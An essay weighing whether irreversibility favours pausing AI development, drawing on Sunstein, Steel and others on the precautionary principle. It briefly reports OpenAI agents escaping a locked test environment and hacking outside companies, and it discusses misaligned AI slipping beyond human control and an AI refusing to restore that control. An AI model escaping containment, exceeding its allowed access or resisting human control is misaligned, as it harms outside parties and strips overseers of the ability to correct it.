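# Does irreversibility favour caution in AI development, or does it cut both ways?

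## What is the argument from irreversibility, and what is the reply that it cuts both ways?

The argument from irreversibility is one of the main reasons people give for building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly, or for not building the most powerful kinds yet. The argument is that nobody gets a second try if the technology goes wrong badly enough, but if the world waits and the technology would have been safe, it can still be built later. Opponents reply that irreversibility cuts both ways, because waiting also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people before a cure arrives. Lawyers and economists debated much the same question in environmental policy before anyone raised it with AI developers.

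An outcome is irreversible, as the term is used here, when nobody can restore the earlier state, or when doing so would take very great effort or expense or a very long time. A city can rebuild a burnt library, but it can't recover a manuscript if the only copy was inside. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The loss of a forest that needs three centuries to grow back is irreversible for most practical purposes.

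Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, and several AI companies say they are trying to build it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. So a future in which people live on indefinitely as powerless dependants of machines could count as an existential catastrophe even if no one is killed.

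### The argument for caution

People put the argument in many ways, but most versions come down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody could undo an existential catastrophe.
3. The world could make up for a delay later.
4. Therefore, for as long as people are unsure how great the danger is, their uncertainty should count in favour of delay.

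The claim that AI *might* cause such a catastrophe is modest. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out that most of the experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, but hold that nobody knows how likely it is and so nobody can dismiss it. Some people do offer numbers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

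The worry stems from how developers make these systems. Nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour line by line. It emerges from automated training, and no engineer can set the system's goals by hand afterwards. Researchers call the task of making an AI pursue the goals people want "alignment", and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve it before superintelligence arrives. Many people reject this worry. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the feared scenarios as "speculative fiction" during the debate over a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That dispute is separate from the one about irreversibility, because someone can agree that AI might end in catastrophe and still think that irreversibility is no argument for delay.

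Extinction is plainly irreversible. Short of extinction, whether people can undo a failure depends on control. Druzin and colleagues sort the possible failures by whether humans still control the system and whether its goals match theirs. A misaligned AI that people still control may do harm, but they can correct it. An aligned AI beyond human control treats people well but leaves them with little say. If the AI is both misaligned and out of control, the failure cannot be reversed, and so, they write, "we may have only one shot at getting this right". Scher and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Economic breakdown, war, or terrorists building new bioweapons with AI's help could each be worse than anything in history, but humanity would probably survive. They put the permanent disempowerment of humanity in a separate class.

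The premise that a delay can be made up for assumes that most of AI's benefits will still be available later. If AI can bring abundant wealth and good medicine in one decade, it can presumably bring them in the next, and people living centuries from now would hardly notice the difference. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) adds that the extra time is useful. One more year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a small fraction of them need to be used well. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift as quickly as it did in February 2020. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed halt in place for as long as alignment takes, potentially decades. They acknowledge drawbacks, including forgone benefits, the loss of the American technological lead and some added danger of authoritarian rule, but they judge the race to superintelligence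 to be riskier.

The argument's conclusion is related to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action against a serious threat before there is proof of harm. The best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the principle, because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much to do. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, called versions like it sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

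Stronger versions of the argument put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. An open letter of late 2025, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public firmly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, likewise wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. The three-premise argument does not go that far by itself. It makes uncertainty a reason for caution but does not establish how strong that reason is.

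"Delay", too, can mean either a pause or pacing. A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable AI models, whether by one company, one country or all of them. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, with a pause as the extreme case.

### Errors of haste, errors of caution, and expected value

Häggström asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Jumping and crashing would be an error of haste, which means going ahead with something that was not safe enough. Waiting when the car would have cleared the gap would be an error of caution, which means holding back from something that was safe enough. Almost everyone would readily choose to wait, because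 an error of caution would lose them only five minutes.

Errors of caution can also do serious harm. Grace mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. If a safe vaccine could have been developed in those decades, the ban was a very large error of caution.

Both terms depend on how safe the technology really was, not on what anyone knew when they decided. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, the Manhattan Project's physicists had not entirely ruled out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. They therefore made no error of haste on this point, though they arguably took a gamble that was not theirs to take.

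The standard way to weigh such gambles is by expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose, to use Häggström's figures, that the release of some new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Then the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average over a great many gambles of the same kind. In any one of them, either nobody dies or everybody does. Häggström thinks the number deserves serious weight but does not treat it as decisive on its own. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give very strange results, and decision theorists have long disagreed about when to trust them.

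The sum above also covers only half of the decision. A full calculation must include what people lose if nobody releases the model. It has no separate entry for irreversibility, because permanence changes the result only if it makes the loss larger or removes choices that people would have wanted later. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra worth a choice has when it keeps later choices open while people are still learning.

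### The reply

According to the symmetry objection, irreversibility supports neither side, because acting and holding back both cause losses that nobody can undo. This does not by itself favour speed. People tend to treat several different objections as this one, but a reader can accept some and reject others. Most of them concern the premise that the world could make up for a delay, which combines several assumptions.

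One version of the reply denies that irreversibility makes catastrophe special, without disputing that premise. It needs no facts about AI, because it starts from the claim that time runs in one direction and so nobody can undo anything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, concedes that any loss is in a sense irreversible for this reason. If missing a bus yesterday is as irreversible as the extinction of a species, then irreversibility does not distinguish an existential catastrophe from anything else. The Industrial Revolution was irreversible too, and people who make this argument often ask whether the world should have delayed it.

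Another version of the reply contradicts the assumption that the people who wait for AI's benefits are the people who will receive them. A patient who dies in the third year of a ten-year pause loses everything that AI medicine might have given them, even though later generations may lose almost nothing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. At that rate, the 8,000 expected deaths in the example above equal about 68 minutes of ordinary mortality. This comparison overstates the case for speed because it assumes that superintelligence would end all such deaths at once.

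The argument for caution assumes that a society that pauses AI development can resume it later in much the same condition, but critics of delay fear lasting stagnation. Bostrom lists recession and a general loss of hope among the ways a pause could backfire, with people coming to see life as a fight over a fixed stock of resources. A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to other dangers, some of which more advanced AI might have reduced. These losses would fall on humanity as a whole, including people not yet born, and could persist even after every legal restriction had lapsed.

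A developer who slows down may also lose the lead and never regain it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is one reason they want a halt that covers every country. Grace reports the common fear that if the careful hold back, the reckless will get there first, and their competence and values will decide what becomes of everyone. These concerns challenge the assumption that whoever waits can later resume from the same position. If the first superintelligence lets its owners fix the course of the future, those who waited will have no later chance to compete.

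Finally, the restrictions might never end. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that the authorities could keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. Grace finds the idea that halted research would never restart too wild to argue with, and expects any delay to be finite by default. The disagreement matters because, if humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe under the definition given earlier, even if AI killed no one.

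The fears about a lost lead and about a permanent ban are in tension, because a careful developer loses its lead only if someone else keeps building, while humanity loses superintelligence for good only if everyone stops. Bostrom sees a trade-off between these risks, since tight worldwide enforcement makes a prohibition more likely to become permanent, but loose enforcement leaves the work to covert programmes and the least cooperative states. Which objection applies to a proposal therefore depends largely on the kind of delay it involves.

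People within the AI companies now disagree about this. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down now, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi collected signers' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open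 Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive, while another OpenAI employee promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever".

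## If time runs one way, is every outcome irreversible?

In one sense, every outcome is irreversible, because nobody can go back and recover what they lost by spending last Tuesday badly. Sunstein gives some everyday examples. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets those working hours back. A couple who go to Greece in July can't later spend that same July somewhere else. If a drilling project in Alaska starts five years late, people don't get the oil in the years when they would otherwise have had it. The last example is the closest to the dispute about AI, because the loss comes from waiting. Sunstein repeated the point in *Irreversibility* (2010) and extended it to medicine and public health.

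Physics seems to support the view that every outcome is irreversible, but only in a sense that is neutral about what anyone should regret. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder of an isolated system does not fall, which is why milk never separates itself from coffee. Uffink's *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* reports that the physicist Max Planck took this law to mean that all natural processes are irreversible. A broken bone heals through many processes that are irreversible in this sense, yet the patient can walk again.

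### Why the description matters

The argument from time shows only that nobody can repeat an event; people may still be able to correct its effects. Someone who misses the 8.10 bus will never catch that bus, but they can take the 8.20 and still be at work by nine.

Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. If they describe it narrowly enough, every act is irreversible by definition. When a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nobody can use that land for anything else that May, but a later government can tear up the road. Where divorce is easy, a couple can end their marriage, but they can't change the fact that they married.

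Hardly any outcome is irreversible if we describe it broadly enough, and saying so is no more useful than saying that every outcome is. If a person in France dies, births restore the size of the French population within minutes. Even human extinction would leave "life on Earth" in place.

People have to decide what they care about before they can ask whether its loss is reversible. Much of the disagreement about delay comes from skipping this step, with one side thinking of humanity as a whole and the other of particular patients. Both can be right, because the same pause can be reversible for humanity and irreversible for patients who die during it. The fact that time runs one way doesn't settle which description should guide policy.

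Sunstein points out that an irreversible change calls for caution only if it is also for the worse and fairly large. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. He compares irreversibility to an amplifier because it makes a serious harm more serious but cannot turn a trivial or welcome change into a harm.

The Industrial Revolution was permanent, and it left most people's descendants far richer, so its permanence alone was no reason to delay it. The argument for caution in AI development concerns permanent *harm*, so most of the comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not apply to it. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt our foresight about AI, since people in 1780 could not have known how industrialisation would turn out.

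Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, also rejects the objection that the notion of irreversibility is empty because all processes are irreversible. He gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses. It is prudent to keep options open when the future is uncertain, people have reason to care that certain goods outlast them, and they may owe it to later generations not to destroy some things. These reasons give people little reason to regret ordinary irreversible events, such as spending an afternoon playing tennis.

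### Four narrower meanings

When people call a loss irreversible and mean more than that time has passed, they usually mean at least one of four things:

- nobody can restore the earlier state;
- restoring it would cost too much or take too long;
- the change closes off later choices;
- the thing lost is unique and has no substitute.

Writers often don't say what they mean by "irreversible". Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened 996 scientific articles and found 91 that used these concepts substantively. About three-quarters of the 91 gave no definition. Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. The word can also serve simply as a warning, and more than a third of the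 articles that used the terms only in passing included one.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, he identifies what the word applies to and whether it only describes or also partly evaluates. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible generally means that no treatment will repair it, while an economist who calls advertising spending irreversible means that the firm cannot get its money back.

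The first two meanings on the list are closely related, and how much they differ depends on the timescale. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility categorical when no reversal is possible, as with the extinction of a species, and relative when it holds only over some period that people care about. The latest glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the relative kind, in which a changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer. By that definition, the melting of a glacier might be irreversible over the period a government plans for but reversible over geological time.

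Choosing the timescale is partly a moral decision. Buhr and colleagues discuss two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A ten-year delay to AI is tiny on a 10,000-year timescale, but someone with eighteen months to live would die before it ended.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a scale rather than a yes-or-no question. He defines it as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system functions. The scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A decision's place on it depends on how long its effects last, how much it would cost to revoke, and whether anything could substitute for what people lose.

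The scale is useful for AI because how hard a decision is to revoke changes with time. A company can withdraw a new model cheaply on its first day. Two years later, hospitals and banks may have built their systems around it, and withdrawing it would be slow and expensive. The release would have become harder to reverse without anyone deciding to make it so.

Substitution is harder to measure. Verbruggen says it depends on how much people value a thing's function relative to its strict identity. Most people care only about a kettle's function, so any other kettle will do, but they care about the identity of their own child. He thinks cost–benefit analysis works well for simpler decisions but less well for complex ones, because they involve trade-offs that are not about money.

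### Sunstein's two conceptions

Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have two separate ideas in mind, which match the last two meanings on the list.

One sense of irreversibility comes from environmental economics and concerns option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Investors pay for it when they buy land whose gold is still too expensive to mine, because they can start digging if costs fall. Outside markets, many people would give up a great deal to keep the possibility of having another child, even if they are not at all sure they want one. Where divorce is difficult, a couple have more reason to take their time before marrying.

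Sunstein uses the term "irreversibility premium" for the extra amount that people should be willing to put into precautions, whether in money, effort or delay. How large the premium should be depends on the details, but it should not be unlimited.

Recent work on risk applies the same concern to people not yet born. In *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, Doorn (2025) considers a proposal to build two dams, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway. They would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas, but would gradually turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake. Doorn argues that justice requires the present generation to preserve the resources that give later generations room to choose. A scheme that keeps people safe can therefore still wrong their descendants by committing them to a world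 they had no say in. She does not treat all such commitments as equally bad, which is sensible because every generation inherits many of them.

Sunstein's other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns incommensurability. Two goods are incommensurable, in his sense, when they differ in kind, so that measuring them on a single scale distorts how people value them. If tigers die out, the world loses something unlike any sum of money. An artificial watercourse would not fully replace a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origin and history. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) allows for such cases by counting a loss as irreparable if people cannot do enough to repair it, even if they can do something.

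This does not make the goods infinitely valuable. People love their friends but will pay only so much to visit them, and parents take some precautions for their children but not every possible one. Sunstein thinks the idea gives us a more vivid sense of why some losses are not mere "costs".

The option-value conception of irreversibility supports spending more on precaution or preparation, at least when the precaution is easy to undo. Sunstein says the incommensurability conception does not suggest any particular approach. Policymakers who adopt it should keep in mind what kind of thing they are trading away, but they must still decide how much of something else to give up for it. Precautions can also destroy things that have no substitute.

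It is awkward to rest the case for caution on humanity's uniqueness, because each person who might die while waiting for a treatment is also unique. Someone who considers the human species irreplaceable can hardly treat individual patients as replaceable by later ones. Uniqueness explains why both losses are grave, but not which one we should prevent if we can't prevent both.

### A delay, a death, a release and an extinction

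Suppose a government makes a company wait a year before releasing a finished AI model, and during that year a patient dies of a disease that doctors could have cured with the model's help. Now suppose instead that the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Finally, suppose a much more powerful AI causes human extinction.

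| | Is the earlier state beyond restoring? | Is restoring it too slow or costly? | Does it close off later choices? | Is the loss unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | The year is gone, but the company can still release the model | Usually not | Few | Usually not |
| A death in that year | Yes | Yes, at any price | All of the patient's, few of society's | Yes |
| Public release of weights | Not in principle | Yes, once copies spread | Yes, above all the choice to withdraw the model | Usually not |
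| Human extinction | Yes | Yes, at any price | All human choices | Yes |

The delay itself is irreversible only in the sense that everything is. The company can release the model once the year is over. It may have lost revenue and fallen behind its rivals, but those are further effects, and someone would have to show separately that they are permanent. The patient's death is also a further effect of the delay. The government can end the delay by lifting its restriction, but that does not reverse the death.

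Releasing a model's weights is almost the reverse of this. The earlier state could in principle be restored, because no law of nature prevents people from finding and deleting every copy. In practice, one forgotten hard drive would defeat the attempt. Taking down the download page would not help much, because removing a cause often leaves its effect in place. *Irreversible onehit and reversible sustaining causation* notes, for example, that if a bookshelf falls and breaks someone's bone, putting the shelf back does not mend the bone.

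*Reversible experiments*, a study of nuclear waste disposal, uses a stricter test for reversibility. People must be able to stop a technology's further development and also undo its undesirable consequences. Published model weights fail both parts of the test, because other people can keep modifying the model after its developer stops, and the developer cannot undo what they do with it. Yet releasing a weak, harmless model is just as hard to reverse as releasing a dangerous one, so a regulator who wants to restrict a release needs evidence of harm as well as permanence.

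If people survived an AI takeover, restoring human control might be physically possible, but only the AI could do it, and it would not want to.

One patient's death and human extinction have the same entries in three of the table's four columns. If "irreversible" means that nobody can restore the earlier state, the death is as final as the extinction, and no later abundance can undo it. Advocates of caution therefore cannot dismiss deaths during a delay as reversible. The two losses differ in how many people they affect and in what they leave for others to decide. After the patient dies, everyone else can still change the policy, release the model and try to save the next patient, whereas extinction leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. The meaning of "irreversible" does not settle whether extinction is also worse than the sum of the deaths it involves.

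## Why did Sunstein say that irreversible harms lie on all sides?

Sunstein's main argument against the precautionary principle is that nearly every measure that guards against one danger creates or prolongs another. A rule against taking any risk will therefore usually rule out the precaution as well. He made this argument about risks in general in 2002 and later extended it to irreversible harm. His remark that every lost afternoon is lost for good is only a small part of his critique.

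### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein aimed the 2002 argument at strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he defined as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. The risk must be scientifically plausible, but the threshold is low. One example is the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists. It calls for precautions before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

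Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a new drug after a short trial. The drug might have side effects that only a longer trial would reveal, so the strong principle rules out approving it now. But some patients might die in the meantime for lack of the drug, so the principle, taken literally, also rules out waiting and leaves the regulator with no permitted option.

Regulation can also push people towards a substitute that has dangers of its own. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and manufacturers who give up asbestos have to use something else, which may also be harmful. The expense of a regulation may itself lead to deaths, because it leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

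Sunstein illustrates how the expense of regulation might cause deaths with a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. In the worst case the old limit was killing over 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six. Researchers had variously estimated that one extra person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs. At those rates, paying for the new limit would lead to about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists. But supporters of the strong principle say that speculative evidence of harm is enough, so they can't dismiss the possible deaths from regulation because the evidence is speculative.

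In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) concludes that the strong principle gives no guidance, because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He writes that it "leads in no directions at all".

If that is right, it's puzzling that so many people find the principle helpful. Sunstein's explanation, developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losing what they have more than they like making an equal gain, so they worry more about the people a new drug might harm than about the patients it might save. Many also assume that nature is benign and distrust new technology. And they overlook how changing one part of a system creates risks in another. The book's conclusion, *A Concluding Note*, gives the 2003 war against Iraq as a possible case of a government increasing danger by trying to prevent it.

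This explains why someone might wrongly believe that caution has no downsides, but it doesn't show that any particular fear is mistaken. Other biases can make people too complacent. Sunstein granted in 2002 that officials may neglect distant dangers and that many people are unrealistically optimistic. He thought the precautionary principle sometimes did good by correcting for this, but he still preferred to weigh the risks openly.

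### Irreversible harm on both sides

One way to avoid paralysis is to apply the principle only to irreversible harms. When the harm on only one side is irreversible, the advice is no longer contradictory, because people can prevent that harm and repair the other later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed such a rule, called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay an irreversibility premium to keep their options open.

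This reasoning draws on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and the judge Richard Posner had already used it to argue for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Some of these gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that waits for better science can't easily undo what it emitted in the meantime. Posner thought modest cuts now would make it cheaper to stop or slow global warming later.

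By 2008 Sunstein thought this argument was correct but incomplete. Countries that burn less coal and oil may build more nuclear power stations, and nuclear power "threatens to produce irreversible harms of its own". Spending on emission cuts is also irreversible in the economist's sense. If a power company replaces a working coal plant and global warming then turns out to be mild, the company can't get its money back. By spending early, it also gives up the chance to wait for better information. Sunstein wrote, "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." The economic argument for keeping options open can therefore favour delaying emission cuts as well as hastening them.

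The nuclear example is the stronger of the two, because a nuclear disaster could do lasting damage of much the same kind as climate change. A wasted billion dollars is easier to replace than a coral reef, because people can earn the money again. A pause in AI development could involve both kinds of loss, since it might leave new data centres idle and lead to patients' deaths.

American judges had met the same difficulty when environmental groups asked them to halt construction projects. Some appeal courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and so favoured a halt. But they made an exception when the halt itself would do irreparable harm, for instance by closing a logging road that workers needed for removing diseased trees before the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. It added that if environmental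 injury was likely, the balance would usually favour a halt.

### What Sunstein did not conclude

Sunstein pointed out that there were irreversible losses on both sides of the climate question, but he did not infer that irreversibility cancels out. He wrote that "everything depends on the likelihood and magnitude of the losses on all sides". After comparing them, he judged that the irreversible losses from climate change justified irreversible spending on emission cuts. He thought it made sense to wait and learn only if people would lose very little by waiting, and he called that assumption increasingly implausible for climate change.

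Sunstein also kept the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, but with three qualifications. Future generations will probably be richer and know more, which is a reason to leave some problems to them. The burden of keeping society's options open may fall on the people least able to bear it, as when rich countries' worries about genetically modified crops keep cheap food from poor countries. People are also sometimes better off giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. This last qualification matters for AI because a temporary pause preserves the choice of whether to build superintelligence, whereas a government that wants to stop its successors from building it is trying to remove that choice.

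Sunstein's position differs from the symmetry objection because he would go on to ask which losses are larger and more likely. Suppose acting now avoids a 10% chance of losing a forest for ever but creates a 10% chance of losing a single tree. Both losses are irreversible, but acting is clearly better because the forest is the larger loss.

Sunstein wrote the works of 2002 to 2008 mainly about environmental and health regulation, and other people have applied them to AI. For example, *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful*, on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, draws on his account of the psychology behind the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2024) has since discussed AI himself in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, warning that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

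Several philosophers and environmental lawyers have replied to the charges of paralysis and incoherence, and a proposal from March 2023 is a useful test of their replies. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. *The right way to regulate AI*, an article in the Oman Observer, describes the signers as following the precautionary principle.

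### Can a precaution forbid itself?

The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), calls the critics' argument the dilemma objection. If the principle means only that people needn't be certain of a danger before guarding against it, it is trivial, because no reasonable person disagrees. If it requires precaution against every plausible and serious danger, it is incoherent, because precautions can be dangerous too.

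Steel thinks the usual replies fail. Some defenders would apply the principle only when the evidence of harm passes a fixed threshold, but the evidence that the precaution is harmful may pass it as well. Others would consider only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection need not consider the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel answers that having one harm in mind is not a good reason to ignore another that is plausible and serious.

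Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel objects that regulating is itself an action, so a government is responsible for harm that its regulation causes. This objection would apply to a government that orders an AI pause. A company that voluntarily stops training has a better claim to be merely refraining from harm, though its shareholders and patients might disagree.

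Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the risk. The philosopher Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains how Steel makes this precise. Any version of the precautionary principle has three parts:

- a harm condition, which states what kind of damage is bad enough to count;
- a knowledge condition, which states how much evidence there must be that an activity could cause it;
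- a recommended precaution.

Steel then adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that when the principle consistently recommends two precautions, people should choose the less costly one.

Steel thinks a carbon tax passes the consistency test. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which he considers catastrophic. Economists estimate that an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output in 2050 by 1% to 3.5%. That is a lot of money, but Steel sees little basis for calling it a catastrophe. So a principle of preventing catastrophes can justify the tax without also ruling it out.

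Applying the test to the proposed six-month pause requires a harm condition. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) list "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among AI's risks. Suppose the rule is that developers should pause for six months if training more powerful models could plausibly lead to such a loss. The rule would count against the pause only if pausing could also plausibly lead to an irreversible loss of control, which might happen if one careful company stopped and a reckless rival overtook it. A pause that covered every developer would be less open to this objection, so the rule might be consistent for a worldwide pause but not for a company acting alone.

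The result depends heavily on how the rule describes the harm. If the rule covers only humanity's loss of control over AI, a patient's death during the pause does not count against the pause. The death would count under a rule against irreversible harm to people in general, and that rule might forbid the pause it recommends. Supporters of a pause could pass Steel's test just by choosing the narrow description, but they would then be ignoring patients in the way that he says surgeons shouldn't ignore resistant bacteria. They need a separate reason to treat the loss of human control as a different kind of harm from these deaths.

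Manson makes the related criticism that Steel never says clearly what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Steel seems to use "irreversible damage" to mean damage that takes a long time to recover from, but he does not say how long recovery must take. If a pause set medical research back by five years, it is hard to tell whether that would count as irreversible under his principle.

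Efficiency raises a more practical problem. Under Steel's principle, strict testing and better security are preferable to a pause if they would reduce the danger as much with fewer drawbacks. Supporters of a pause would have to show that these measures are not good enough, and many do argue this.

Steel shows that strong precautions need not contradict themselves. He also argues that the critics' charge of paralysis applies to their own approach. If officials must show that a precaution's expected benefits exceed its expected costs before they act, scientific uncertainty may prevent them from ever acting.

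### Is the principle incoherent?

Sunstein had objected that the strong principle contradicts itself when there are risks on both sides. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection, arguing that even a mild version conflicts with other rules of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains Peterson's argument and rejects it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

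Peterson considers a person who can judge that one outcome is more likely than another but can't put exact probabilities on them. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to warrant precaution. He thinks every supporter of the precautionary principle should accept at least this rule: if two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and both outcomes have a non-negligible chance of happening, people should prefer the action whose fatal outcome is sufficiently less likely.

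He combines this rule with three general conditions:

- people can put their options in a consistent order of preference;
- they never prefer an option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens;
- if a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four requirements. Since the three general conditions seem reasonable to him, he blames the precautionary rule.

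Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but not its premises. He objects that Peterson's minimal rule depends only on the single most likely fatal outcome of each action. His counterexample is a leak at a nuclear power station, given here with probabilities added for illustration. Under plan Y, the repair team dies in one set of circumstances, with a probability of 20%. Under plan X, the team dies in any of eight other sets of circumstances, each with a probability of 5%, for a total of 40%. Yet it favours X, which no sensible supporter of precaution would choose, because the rule compares only 5% with 20%.

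The same flaw would distort a decision about an AI pause. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, helping terrorists make a bioweapon, or setting off a war. If we looked only at the most likely of these, we could underestimate the total danger of going ahead. We could also make the danger look smaller by splitting each possibility into more specific ones.

Boyer-Kassem also points out that Peterson's argument works only when people can list all the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when people can't do this. For example, chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators, unexpectedly turned out to damage the ozone layer. Similar surprises could well come from AI that is more capable than any human. But a long pause might have unforeseen effects too, so ignorance of the possible outcomes doesn't automatically favour either side.

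His remaining objection is to the third general condition, which assumes that people can trade fatal outcomes against non-fatal ones. He thinks the point of precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them. Most supporters of an AI pause would find this defence awkward, because they usually say that a smaller chance of extinction is worth a period of slower growth, which is the sort of trade the condition allows.

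Rejecting such trades would not settle the case for a pause either. Boyer-Kassem's own examples of fatal outcomes include human deaths, and both AI and a pause may cause them. Even if we refuse to weigh deaths against money, we still have to decide how to weigh some deaths against others. Boyer-Kassem claims only to have shown that Peterson's argument fails, not that the precautionary principle is coherent. Sunstein's objection still holds, because it requires only serious harms on both sides.

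### Are the risks on the two sides comparable?

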